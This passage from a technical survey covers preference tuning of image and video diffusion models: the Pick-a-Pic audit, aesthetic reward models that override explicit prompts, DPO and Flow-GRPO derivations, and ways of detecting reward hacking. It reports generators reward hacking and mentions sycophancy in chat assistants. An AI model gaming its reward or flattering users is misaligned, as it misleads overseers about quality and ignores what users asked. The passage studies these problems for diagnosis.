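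Raters comparing two images also can't see how varied a model's outputs are. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to images made with a scale of 3. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance reduces variety, so these choices, though each was reasonable, together favored a setting that makes a model's images more alike. Showing raters more images at once would help. Jena and colleagues showed 36 people two grids of nine images side by side, each grid from a different model but the same prompt, and asked about variety as well as quality.

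People who appear in a picture, or resemble those who do, have no say in the comparison. Abdel Magid and colleagues audited Pick-a-Pic using ten random samples of 1,000 examples from its training data. For each example, they kept the image the user had chosen (or a random one for ties), ran an object detector on it, and looked at what often appeared with words such as "woman" and "girl". Among the chosen images they found pornography, sexualized pictures of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material.

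In the examples they traced back, none of this was in the prompts. The prompt "Japanese redhead woman" had produced a naked figure. Kirstain and colleagues had filtered the data with a list of forbidden phrases, but a filter on prompts can't catch what an image model adds by itself. The audit doesn't estimate how common the material was. It also doesn't prove that users wanted it, because the app offered a new image only after the user had judged the current pair. Someone faced with two bad images might click on either, and the reward model is trained to treat that click as approval.

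When Abdel Magid and colleagues reported the problem, Kirstain and colleagues promptly took the dataset offline. By then they had trained PickScore on it, and other researchers had used PickScore to rank and improve models. Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that some of the synthetic pictures might replicate real abuse material, because image models can memorize training pictures.

Some evidence suggests that the problem carries over into tuned models. Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion models on PickScore and on HPSv2, and noticed that the PickScore models produced more "NSFW" images (not safe for work, a label that includes nudity), even from innocent prompts. They attribute this to the many NSFW prompts in Pick-a-Pic. ChatGPT had cleaned up the prompts in HPSv2's data. The observation appears in an appendix without counts, so it does little more than justify a proper test. They also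 thought the PickScore models made more attractive pictures.

Better questions could close some of these gaps. Experts could rate diagrams, and a separate safety check could reject an image whatever its score. But better questions wouldn't resolve a conflict between what most raters like and what a particular user asked for.

### When the user asks for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested that conflict. They took 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four "bad" attributes, such as blur, muddy colors, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. The descriptions of these attributes came from VisionReward's instructions to annotators, where they defined the low ratings. Ten image models then generated images from both the original and rewritten captions.

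The table gives average HPSv3 scores. Every image is scored against the *original* caption, so the scores mostly reflect conventional quality. A model that follows the rewritten prompt should score low in the last column.

| Model | Main aim of its tuning | Score, original prompt | Score, "bad" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably looks | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Looks (HPSv2.1) and match to prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 |
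| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base model | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Looks | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | Looks | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Undisclosed | 12.1 | 2.7 |

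DanceFlux barely responded to the request. In about 64% of cases, its "bad" image matched the rewritten prompt no better than its ordinary image did, according to a vision-language model whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

Guo and colleagues compared DanceFlux, Playground and a model tuned on PickScore with their respective base models. On the rewritten prompts, all three produced images with significantly higher HPSv3 scores than the base model's ($p < 10^{-10}$). DanceFlux and Playground also failed the request significantly more often, but the PickScore model did not ($p = 0.57$). Its images were prettier than the user wanted, but they changed in the direction the prompt asked for about as often as the base model's. The evidence for Playground is mixed, because its score started higher than Stable Diffusion XL's but fell by about as much. So the evidence that tuning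 for looks makes a model override its prompt is strong for DanceFlux and weaker for the other two.

They then gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both images, and checked whether the image that fitted the request got the higher score.

| Scorer | Fitting image scored higher |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| BLIP | 97% |

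BLIP and CLIP learned to match images with text and had no training on preferences. Their results show that the requests were simple enough for a small network to recognize, but the test may overstate their ability, since a score that reacts to the single word "blurry" would often be right. HPSv3 did worse than chance, even though it had the largest and most carefully filtered set of comparisons in the group.

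HPSv3 did no better with emotions. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, and used prompts that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 preferred the correct, edited face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP preferred it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. DanceFlux could draw happy people on request, but it often made people who were supposed to be angry or frightened look neutral or even cheerful.

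In the paper, HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images get about 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put human art tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. These comparisons aren't the best evidence, because they compare images for different prompts, and the training data doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

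A test with photographs avoids most of that difficulty. The researchers collected 2,928 pictures from professional photography sites that were blurred, grainy or badly exposed, apparently on purpose. For each one they generated a clean image of the same content, then had HPSv3 score both against a prompt that described both the content and the style. The clean images scored 5.9 points higher on average, even though they ignored the style. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that raters would choose the clean image more than 99% of the time, which seems unlikely if they had read the prompt.

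### Is a popular default a problem?

Most people who type "a dog on a beach" want an attractive picture, and they shouldn't have to ask for decent lighting. Blur and bad composition are usually mistakes, and few users ask for them. Reward models are good at identifying attractive pictures. When Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt and used PickScore to select the best, raters preferred the selected image to the ordinary output 71% of the time.

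Guo and colleagues object only when the default overrides an explicit request. They reply that only one of the attributes they tested, lack of clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even that deliberately. Their best evidence is Nano Banana, which scored 12.1 on ordinary prompts, about the same as Flux Dev, but 2.7 when the prompt asked for something ugly. A system can evidently please most people by default and still follow unusual instructions. If so, developers can't defend DanceFlux's behavior as an unavoidable result of making good pictures.

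The paper's broader claims have less support. It argues that polished outputs lead users to want what the model gives them, which it calls "reversed alignment", but it didn't study any users over time. Calling the result "aesthetic authoritarianism" seems excessive when anyone can switch to a model that does what they ask. The prompts were also artificial, each combining several image flaws, and the study doesn't estimate how often real users want such pictures. It does show that a reward model can score the wrong image higher even when the prompt is clear, so a higher HPSv3 score is poor evidence that a model serves its users better.

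Guo and colleagues report that the team at Krea, a company that makes image generators, objects to the default of averaging people's tastes because it produces a compromise that leaves nobody happy. Suppose half of users give a vividly colored picture 9 out of 10 and a muted one 2, while the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives something in between a 6. The vivid and muted pictures both average 5.5, so the in-between picture wins even though it is nobody's favorite.

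Krea's solution was to tune a model to its own team's taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the result as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated "AI look". In Guo and colleagues' tests, it followed the "bad" prompts best of the four Flux models, though this may be because it started from a version of Flux that had not been tuned for looks. An opinionated model suits people who share its makers' taste, so this approach works best when users have several models to choose from. With Krea 2, Krea also released the model from before this kind of tuning, which it describes as diverse and highly malleable, so that others can tune it to their own taste.

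### Comparison with sycophancy

Guo and colleagues describe the cheerful faces as a symptom of optimizing for "likeability rather than truth", and mention a related problem, the sycophancy that chat assistants can develop when they learn from human ratings. The causes are similar, in that people reward what they enjoy at the moment of rating, and training reinforces whatever they reward.

DanceFlux adapts too little to its user, unlike a sycophantic assistant, which adapts so much that it finds something to agree with when a user says the Earth is flat. A user who wants a bleak picture gets the same glossy one that an average rater would like. A test for sycophancy changes the user's stated opinion and checks whether the answer changes with it, so a model that ignored its user would pass. A closer equivalent of sycophancy in images would be a photo editor that made users look a little slimmer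 when they had asked only for a new background. That would flatter the person using it, who might well give it a high rating.

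## Tuning the model on preference pairs and rewards

Developers can use preference pairs or a reward model to tune the generator itself. Most tuning methods share the goal given earlier, to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished image is impractical to compute, and the methods differ in how they work around this and in the data they need.

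### Reweighting the reference model

For each condition, the objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

$Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, solve it for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,c)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z(c) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

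The first term on the right is the same for every $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $p = p^*$.

The ideal tuned model is therefore the reference model with its outputs reweighted by their rewards, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. Suppose the reward model scores women 7.1 and men 7.0, as in the earlier nurse example, and the reference model draws both equally often. The ideal tuned model then draws women 52.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 73% with $\beta = 0.1$, and more than 99% with $\beta = 0.02$. Lai and colleagues warn that a small $\beta$ reduces variety and can make training unstable or prone to reward hacking.

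The same formula gives the reward difference needed to reach a chosen mix. If the reference model draws women 96% of the time and the specification asks for an even split, pictures of men need a reward higher by $\beta\ln 24$, or about $3.2\beta$. This difference depends on the reference model and $\beta$, not on how much people like the pictures. A reward model trained on comparisons would produce it only by accident, so a developer who wants a particular distribution has to design a reward for it or use another control, such as prompt rewriting.

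Because $p^*$ is a multiple of $p_{\text{ref}}$, tuning in this ideal form can't add pictures that the reference model would never generate or, as long as rewards are finite, completely remove ones that it does. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues note in their survey of diffusion alignment that further training on harmless data can bring back unsafe concepts that safety tuning had suppressed.

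One could sample from $p^*$ without any training by generating many images from the reference model and keeping each with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With a small $\beta$, this would discard nearly all of them. Tuning does the extra computation once, during training, instead of every time someone wants an image.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers introduced it for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues soon adapted it for diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. Stability AI used Diffusion-DPO on its large Stable Diffusion 3 models.

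The derivation starts by solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\ln Z(c)$$

Any tuned model thus has an implicit reward, which is high for images that it generates more often than the reference model does. Now put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a rater prefers image $x^+$ to image $x^-$. Both images have the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(c)$ cancel:

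$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^-) = \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x^+|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+|c)} - \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x^-|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-|c)}\right)$$

DPO replaces $p^*$ with the model in training, $p_\theta$, and adjusts its weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) explains that, if this succeeds, the model converges to the same $p^*$ that reinforcement learning would aim for using the reward implied by those choices.

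A language model can compute the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model can reach the same image along many paths, each a series of progressively less noisy images, so the image's probability is a sum over all those paths. Wallace and colleagues compared paths instead of finished images because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. They had no practical way to find the paths the model would have taken to an existing image, so they used paths made by adding noise to that image.

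They then applied Jensen's inequality. Because $-\ln\sigma$ is convex, the average loss over single steps, suitably scaled, is at least as large as the loss for the whole path. Lowering that average therefore lowers an upper limit on the whole-path loss, and it requires only one random step per training pair. Each step follows a bell curve, whose logarithm is a squared distance, so the probabilities become denoising errors. The limit is only approximate, because the noised paths differ slightly from those the model would generate.

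*AGFSync* (2024), which tunes on feedback from AI models instead of people, gives the resulting loss in full. Write $e_\theta^+$ for the tuned model's squared error when it estimates the noise added to the preferred image, $e_{\text{ref}}^+$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image, and $e^-$ for the errors on the rejected image. If $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level, then

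$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\Big(-k\big[(e_\theta^+ - e_{\text{ref}}^+) - (e_\theta^- - e_{\text{ref}}^-)\big]\Big)\right]$$

At the start of tuning, the model equals the reference, so both differences are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the errors are as follows, with an illustrative $k$ of 200.

| Image | Tuned model's error | Reference model's error | Difference |
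|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.090 | 0.100 | −0.010 |
| Rejected | 0.125 | 0.120 | +0.005 |

The term in square brackets is $-0.010 - 0.005 = -0.015$, and multiplying it by $-k$ gives 3. Since $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, the loss has fallen to about 0.049.

Part of that fall came from the model getting worse at denoising the rejected image. The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both images. If the error on the preferred image had risen to 0.110 and the error on the rejected image to 0.145, the differences would be +0.010 and +0.025, the bracket would again be −0.015, and the loss would again be 0.049. DPO never generates an image during training, so nothing in the procedure would reveal this damage.

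In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the model's errors on the preferred and rejected images while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Both errors tended to rise even as the gap between them widened, and image quality could deteriorate. The same weights process both images, so a change that makes the model worse on the rejected image may also make it worse on the preferred one.

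### Two repairs

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever it would do such harm. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which changing the weights would raise each error fastest. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ scales the push away from the rejected image, one training step changes the error on the preferred image by approximately

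$$-\eta\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \lambda\,g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

Suppose $\|g^+\|^2 = 1$ and $g^+\cdot g^- = 2$. Standard DPO corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, so the error on the preferred image rises by $\eta$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the error stays the same, and any smaller value lowers it. If $g^+\cdot g^-$ is zero or negative, raising the error on the rejected image does not raise the error on the preferred one, so $\lambda$ needs no limit.

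Calculating these gradients over all the weights for every pair would take too much compute, so the method uses gradients at the network's output and adds a safety margin. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Fu and colleagues report better scores than existing DPO methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Ovis-U1, a newer model that also edits images. The scores came from automatic measures of preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt, which are weaker evidence than human comparisons.

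Diffusion models tuned with DPO can also overfit. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) shows this in a toy experiment that replaces images with points on a plane. The points form eight round clusters, four labeled good and four bad. A small diffusion model tuned with DPO drifted away from the ideal distribution, and when training went on too long, it stopped producing some of the good points as well (mode collapse).

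The paper's solution is to tune only lightly and exaggerate the effect during sampling, just as guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

At $w = 1$ this is the DPO-tuned model, and larger values go further in the same direction. A variant trains one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and uses the difference between them as guidance. This avoids the problem Fu and colleagues found, because neither copy has to get worse at anything.

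Jiang and colleagues had six automatic scorers compare each method's images with those of the untuned model, on two sets of prompts.

| Method | Average win rate, Stable Diffusion XL | Average win rate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| Guidance from a DPO-tuned model | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| Guidance from two separate copies | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The simpler version helped only on the larger model, while the version with two copies helped on both. Scores improved as $w$ rose to about 6 and then declined. Guidance from a DPO-tuned model doubles image generation time because two networks run at every step. Jiang and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the guided output. This network avoids the extra time and still beat both the untuned model and ordinary DPO.

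### Denoising as a series of decisions

DPO learns from existing images, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates new ones during training. A program scores these images, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring ones more likely. An early shortcut was to train the model on its own images with the ordinary loss, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. This method treats each image as if the model had produced it in a single step, so it relies on a rough approximation of the image's probability.

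Denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO, which Black and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the approximation by treating each denoising step as a decision.

| Element of a decision process | In image generation |
|---|---|
| State | The condition, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next, slightly less noisy image |
| Policy | The model's distribution over that next image, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
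| Reward | Zero until the last step, then $r(x_0,c)$ for the finished image |

The probability of a finished image is out of reach, but the probability of a single step is easy to compute, since the step is a draw from a bell curve whose center and width are known. DDPO generates an image, scores it, and changes the weights in the direction

$$r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)$$

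One version of DDPO makes each step in generating an image more likely, in proportion to the image's reward. A second version updates the model several times on each batch of images. It corrects for how much the model has changed since generating them, and caps the correction so that no single update changes the model too much.

The scorer can be any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues rewarded images for looking good, for matching the prompt, and for compressing well, though compression has nothing to do with human judgment. On these tasks, DDPO did better than training on reward-weighted images.

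The method's weakness is that it scores the whole path with a single number. If a picture has three cups instead of four, the mistake may have occurred in the early steps, which set the structure, but the later steps that drew the cups well are penalized equally. Updates are therefore noisy, and Liu and colleagues' survey describes methods of this type as unstable at large scale. Some later methods provide a reward at every step. Another, called PRDP, has the model predict the difference in reward between two of its own images, which brings reinforcement learning closer to ordinary supervised training.

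DDPO's objective had no KL penalty. DPOK, a similar method from the same year, included one. The penalty sums the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps. This sum is easy to compute and can't be smaller than the divergence between the distributions of finished images.

### Flow-GRPO

DDPO needs a sampler whose steps are random. Most recent image and video generators use flow matching, which normally adds no randomness after the starting noise, so each noisy image has exactly one successor. Reinforcement learning then has no alternative steps to try and no convenient step probabilities to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues designed *Flow-GRPO* (2025) for these models.

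Their solution is to add randomness without changing what the sampler produces overall. For the straight-line version of flow matching, the network's velocity $v$ also provides an estimate of the noise in the current image, $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. For a step of size $h$ towards the finished image, the random sampler computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left(v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z$$

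where $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. With $\sigma_t = 0$, this is the usual deterministic step. Otherwise it removes a little extra noise to make room for the fresh noise. With small steps and an accurate network, the images at each noise level have the same distribution as before, even though individual paths now wander. The next image is again a draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute. So is the KL penalty, which is proportional to the squared difference between the tuned and reference models' velocities.

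With too little fresh noise, the model explored few alternatives and improved slowly, while too much degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed. Generating training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward, so rough images were good enough to learn from. The tuned model still used 40 steps when tested.

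GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from language models. It judges each output against others for the same prompt, which removes the need for a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. For a group of $G$ images with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the steps that led to the fourth image more likely and those that led to the other three less likely. As in DDPO, a cap limits how far one batch can move the model.

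Rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.84 would give the same four advantages. This helps when small differences are real, as with a program that measures spelling, but it amplifies noise when the differences are mostly noise in a reward model. If all the images in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them, so a prompt that it always fails completely provides no guidance.

Liu and colleagues applied Flow-GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with separate runs for different rewards. For text on signs, the reward was one minus the share of characters that would need correcting. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets a reward of 0.75.

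| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all tasks | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, relative position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval, with 20 kinds of object left out of training | 64% | 90% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Text on signs | 59% | 92% |

The main runs kept the KL penalty, which lengthened training but protected the quality and variety of the images.

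These are large gains, but the GenEval detector supplied both the reward and the final score, so the 95% shows that the model learned to satisfy the detector on new prompts from the same templates. The 92% for text is an average that includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 92% of signs were free of errors. T2I-CompBench++, which tests different objects and relations, gives better evidence of general improvement. On that test, the score for relative position in the picture rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for number from 0.593 to 0.675, while the score for texture fell slightly. The result for five and six objects also shows that the model learned something about number that extends beyond its training examples, though it still got more than half of these prompts wrong.

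### Backpropagating through the reward

Reinforcement learning uses only the final score. If the scorer is a neural network, such as PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward, we can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about three million such values, which are far more informative than a single number. Training can pass this information back through the denoising steps to the model's weights by backpropagation.

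Backpropagation uses a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every denoising step. ReFL, the earliest of these methods, stops at a random step, predicts the finished image from there, and scores that prediction. DRaFT and AlignProp score the actual finished image. They save memory by recomputing some intermediate results and by training only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA. DRTune trains on a selection of steps and blocks part of the gradient, so it can train early steps with reasonable memory and compute.

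According to Liu and colleagues' survey, this approach learns from fewer images than reinforcement learning does and avoids its noisy updates. But the gradient also pushes the model towards images that the reward network scores highly by mistake, so scores can rise while the images get worse. To counter this, DRaFT's developers tried stopping early, adding a KL penalty and shrinking the LoRA after training, and found that shrinking the LoRA worked best. Shrinking moves the model part of the way back to the reference model, whereas the guidance of Jiang and colleagues pushes a lightly tuned model further away from it.

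Training a model by backpropagating through a reward requires a reward that changes smoothly with the image. A detector's count of giraffes jumps from three to four, so it gives no gradient to show how the pixels should change. A reward for counting therefore generally requires reinforcement learning or a smooth substitute for the count.

### A reward for consistent geometry in video

Video models often produce scenes with inconsistent geometry, such as walls that shift as the camera moves. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Flow-GRPO to tune video generators to keep the geometry consistent. The reward comes from a network that estimates, for each frame, where the camera is, how far away each visible point is, and which points are moving, so it doesn't use human ratings.

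One part of the reward is for smooth camera motion. The program measures how much the camera's velocity changes between frames, divides that by the sum of the speeds before and after the change, and averages the result over the clip to get an error $e$. The score is $1/(1+e)$. A camera that moves forward one unit per frame has $e = 0$ and scores 1. A camera that jerks forward one unit and then back one unit has $e = 2/(1+1) = 1$ and scores 0.5. Dividing by speed is sensible because a shaky camera can't improve its score just by scaling down all its movement. The program scores rotation in the same way and averages the two scores.

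The other part checks whether the scene's geometry is consistent across frames. The program combines the stationary points from all frames into a single three-dimensional model, calculates how deep the scene should appear from each camera position, and compares this with the depth estimated for that frame. The penalty is the average error in the three worst frames, so a brief failure isn't averaged away by many good frames.

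An and colleagues generated 64 videos per prompt and computed the advantages separately for the two parts, then averaged them. Modern video models work on a compressed version of the video and decode it into frames at the end. Decoding every candidate for scoring takes a lot of computation, so the researchers connected the geometry network directly to the compressed version. This reduced the time to score four videos from 54.7 to 41.3 seconds. A single processor scoring four at a time would still need 11 minutes for each group of 64, before any training.

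They compared the method with two that use DPO on pairs ranked by geometric consistency. The table gives results for Wan2.2-5B, an open video model. The win rates are against the untuned model, so 50% means no improvement. The untuned model's geometric error was 0.142.

| Method | Motion, still scenes | Motion, moving scenes | Visual quality, moving scenes | Geometric error, still scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
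| Epipolar-DPO | 59.0% | 54.5% | 38.0% | 0.101 |
| VideoGPA (also DPO) | 60.5% | 54.0% | 40.0% | 0.098 |
| VGGRPO | 68.4% | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.093 |

VGGRPO did best on every measure here. On a smaller model, Epipolar-DPO had a slightly lower geometric error (0.098 against VGGRPO's 0.102). The win rates are predictions of human preference from a reward model called VideoReward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using reinforcement learning instead of DPO, because the DPO methods also used different rewards, which assume a stationary scene. That assumption probably explains much of why they did poorly when things moved.

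On a standard set of captions, VGGRPO improved most measures of quality but slightly reduced the amount of movement, from 0.424 to 0.396. An and colleagues attribute the drop to less camera shake. That is plausible, but the measure adds up all movement in the frame, so the drop could also come from the model learning to generate calmer scenes, which are easier to keep consistent.

The reward covers only part of what matters for a world model, because it measures only whether the frames agree with each other. A generated video of a street can be perfectly consistent but look nothing like the real street or fail to respond to the driver's steering. A developer could add a reward for following the commanded camera path, since the network used for the consistency reward already estimates where the camera went.

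### Choosing a method

The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning depends mostly on how the outputs can be judged. If a developer has only a set of human choices between outputs, DPO can train on them directly. If a program can reliably score any new image, reinforcement learning can improve exactly what the program measures.

| Method | What it needs | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A fixed set of preference pairs | Collecting good pairs |
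| Reinforcement learning | A scorer for any new output | Generating and scoring many outputs |
| Backpropagation through the reward | A scorer that is a neural network | Memory |
| Guidance by a reward during sampling | A scorer, but no training | Slower generation for every user |

DPO takes much less computation per update than Flow-GRPO. For each pair, a DPO update runs the tuned and reference models on two noisy images, which takes four passes through a network. A Flow-GRPO update with, for example, a group of 16 images and 10 steps takes 160 passes just to generate the images. Guidance during sampling is easy to set up, but it usually achieves less. When An and colleagues used their geometry reward this way, without tuning the model, the win rate for motion was only 52.4%.

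DPO's efficiency depends on having preference pairs that suit the model. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that most public preference data consist of images from versions of Stable Diffusion, and they warn against using them to tune other models. If both images in a pair are worse than what the current model would generate, DPO still pulls the model towards the better of the two, which may make it worse. Lai and colleagues recommend collecting pairs from models similar to the one being trained. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's own latest images, but these may be unlike the images the scorer was trained on.

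The survey also discusses theoretical work on which approach learns more from limited data. Reinforcement learning does better when the reward is easier to learn than good behavior is, but DPO can do better in the long run when the true reward is extremely complex. This fits the examples above. Checking that a picture has four giraffes is much easier than drawing them, while nobody has a simple rule for what makes a picture attractive.

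Direct comparisons mostly favor reinforcement learning over DPO, but they aren't conclusive. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, which the method's own developers ran, reinforcement learning beat a version of DPO for flow models by a large margin, even when DPO collected new pairs during training. The survey cites research in which well-tuned reinforcement learning outperformed DPO on complex tasks, but it also describes reinforcement learning as less stable and harder to scale.

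The two approaches may also fail differently, even though they share the target $p^*$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, which is large when the model generates images that should be rare. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) argues that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the model leaves out images that should be common. In theory, an imperfect model tuned by reinforcement learning should lose some of the target's variety, and one tuned by DPO should keep some bad images. But DPO can also lose variety when it overfits, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' toy experiment.

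Newer methods increasingly combine these approaches. SPO, for example, trains extra reward models during DPO to judge newly generated images at individual denoising steps. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion XL, SPO's images had a higher PickScore than the untuned model's 89% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. But on CLIP, which measures how well images follow their prompts, SPO's images scored higher than the untuned model's only 33% of the time, compared with 62% for DPO.

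A newer difficulty is that fast generators, which produce an image in one or two steps, leave almost no sequence of decisions to reinforce. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that standard reinforcement learning fails on such models. LaSRO addresses this by training a smooth substitute for the reward that works on compressed images, then following the substitute's gradient. In *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) interpret much of the recent work on flow models more generally as a search for practical updates when the model's probabilities are hard to compute. Most of that work is on controlling robots and other agents.

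## Detecting reward hacking and loss of variety

Every tuning method raises whatever score the developer chooses, but a higher score doesn't always mean better pictures. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that make the output worse by the standard the score was supposed to represent. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem partly to the way a reward reduces many things people care about to one number, so that very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a program that counts giraffes gives four giraffes on a blank background, which is easier to draw, the same full marks as four giraffes on a detailed savanna.

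Extra automatic scores take little work to compute at every checkpoint, so they usually give the earliest warning. Comparing images from different seeds takes more work, and having people inspect the images takes the most.

### Other scores fall

A developer can check for reward hacking by tracking scores that are not used in training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, did this while tuning an image model on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two scores that predict human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. At step 200, the CLIP score was up by 3.4% and the preference scores had hardly moved, so a single check at that point would have missed the later decline.

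Averages can also hide hacking, because large gains on some images cancel losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat a baseline on every score and the share that do worse on every score. With their own tuning method, 48% of images improved on two scores at once, but only 17% on all four.

The decline may affect only some prompts. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, Black, Janner and colleagues tuned one model on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward. A separate aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 scored images for "four wolves in the park", but not for the other three prompts.

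Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same model, Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro can also converse about pictures, but the researchers used it only as a generator. It builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

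- HPS, the human preference score that earlier sections called HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well and had striking, oversaturated colors. The scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM made the images match their prompts better but lowered their preference, aesthetic and quality scores, and the scenes became simple arrangements of the requested objects with little else in them. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, though the colors were still too strong.

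Training on a flawed reward doesn't always damage a model. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade images generated from WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". After training on HPS, the small version of Janus-Pro improved in realism from 0.36 to 0.45, while the large version fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Perhaps the weaker model had more to gain before the reward's flaws began to hurt it. If so, a trial run on a small model could make a reward look safer than it is.

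Experiments with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow-matching models, show how little one can learn from the score used in training. Liu and colleagues trained on each task with and without the KL penalty. They then generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and scored them with measures including DeQA, a model that rates image quality.

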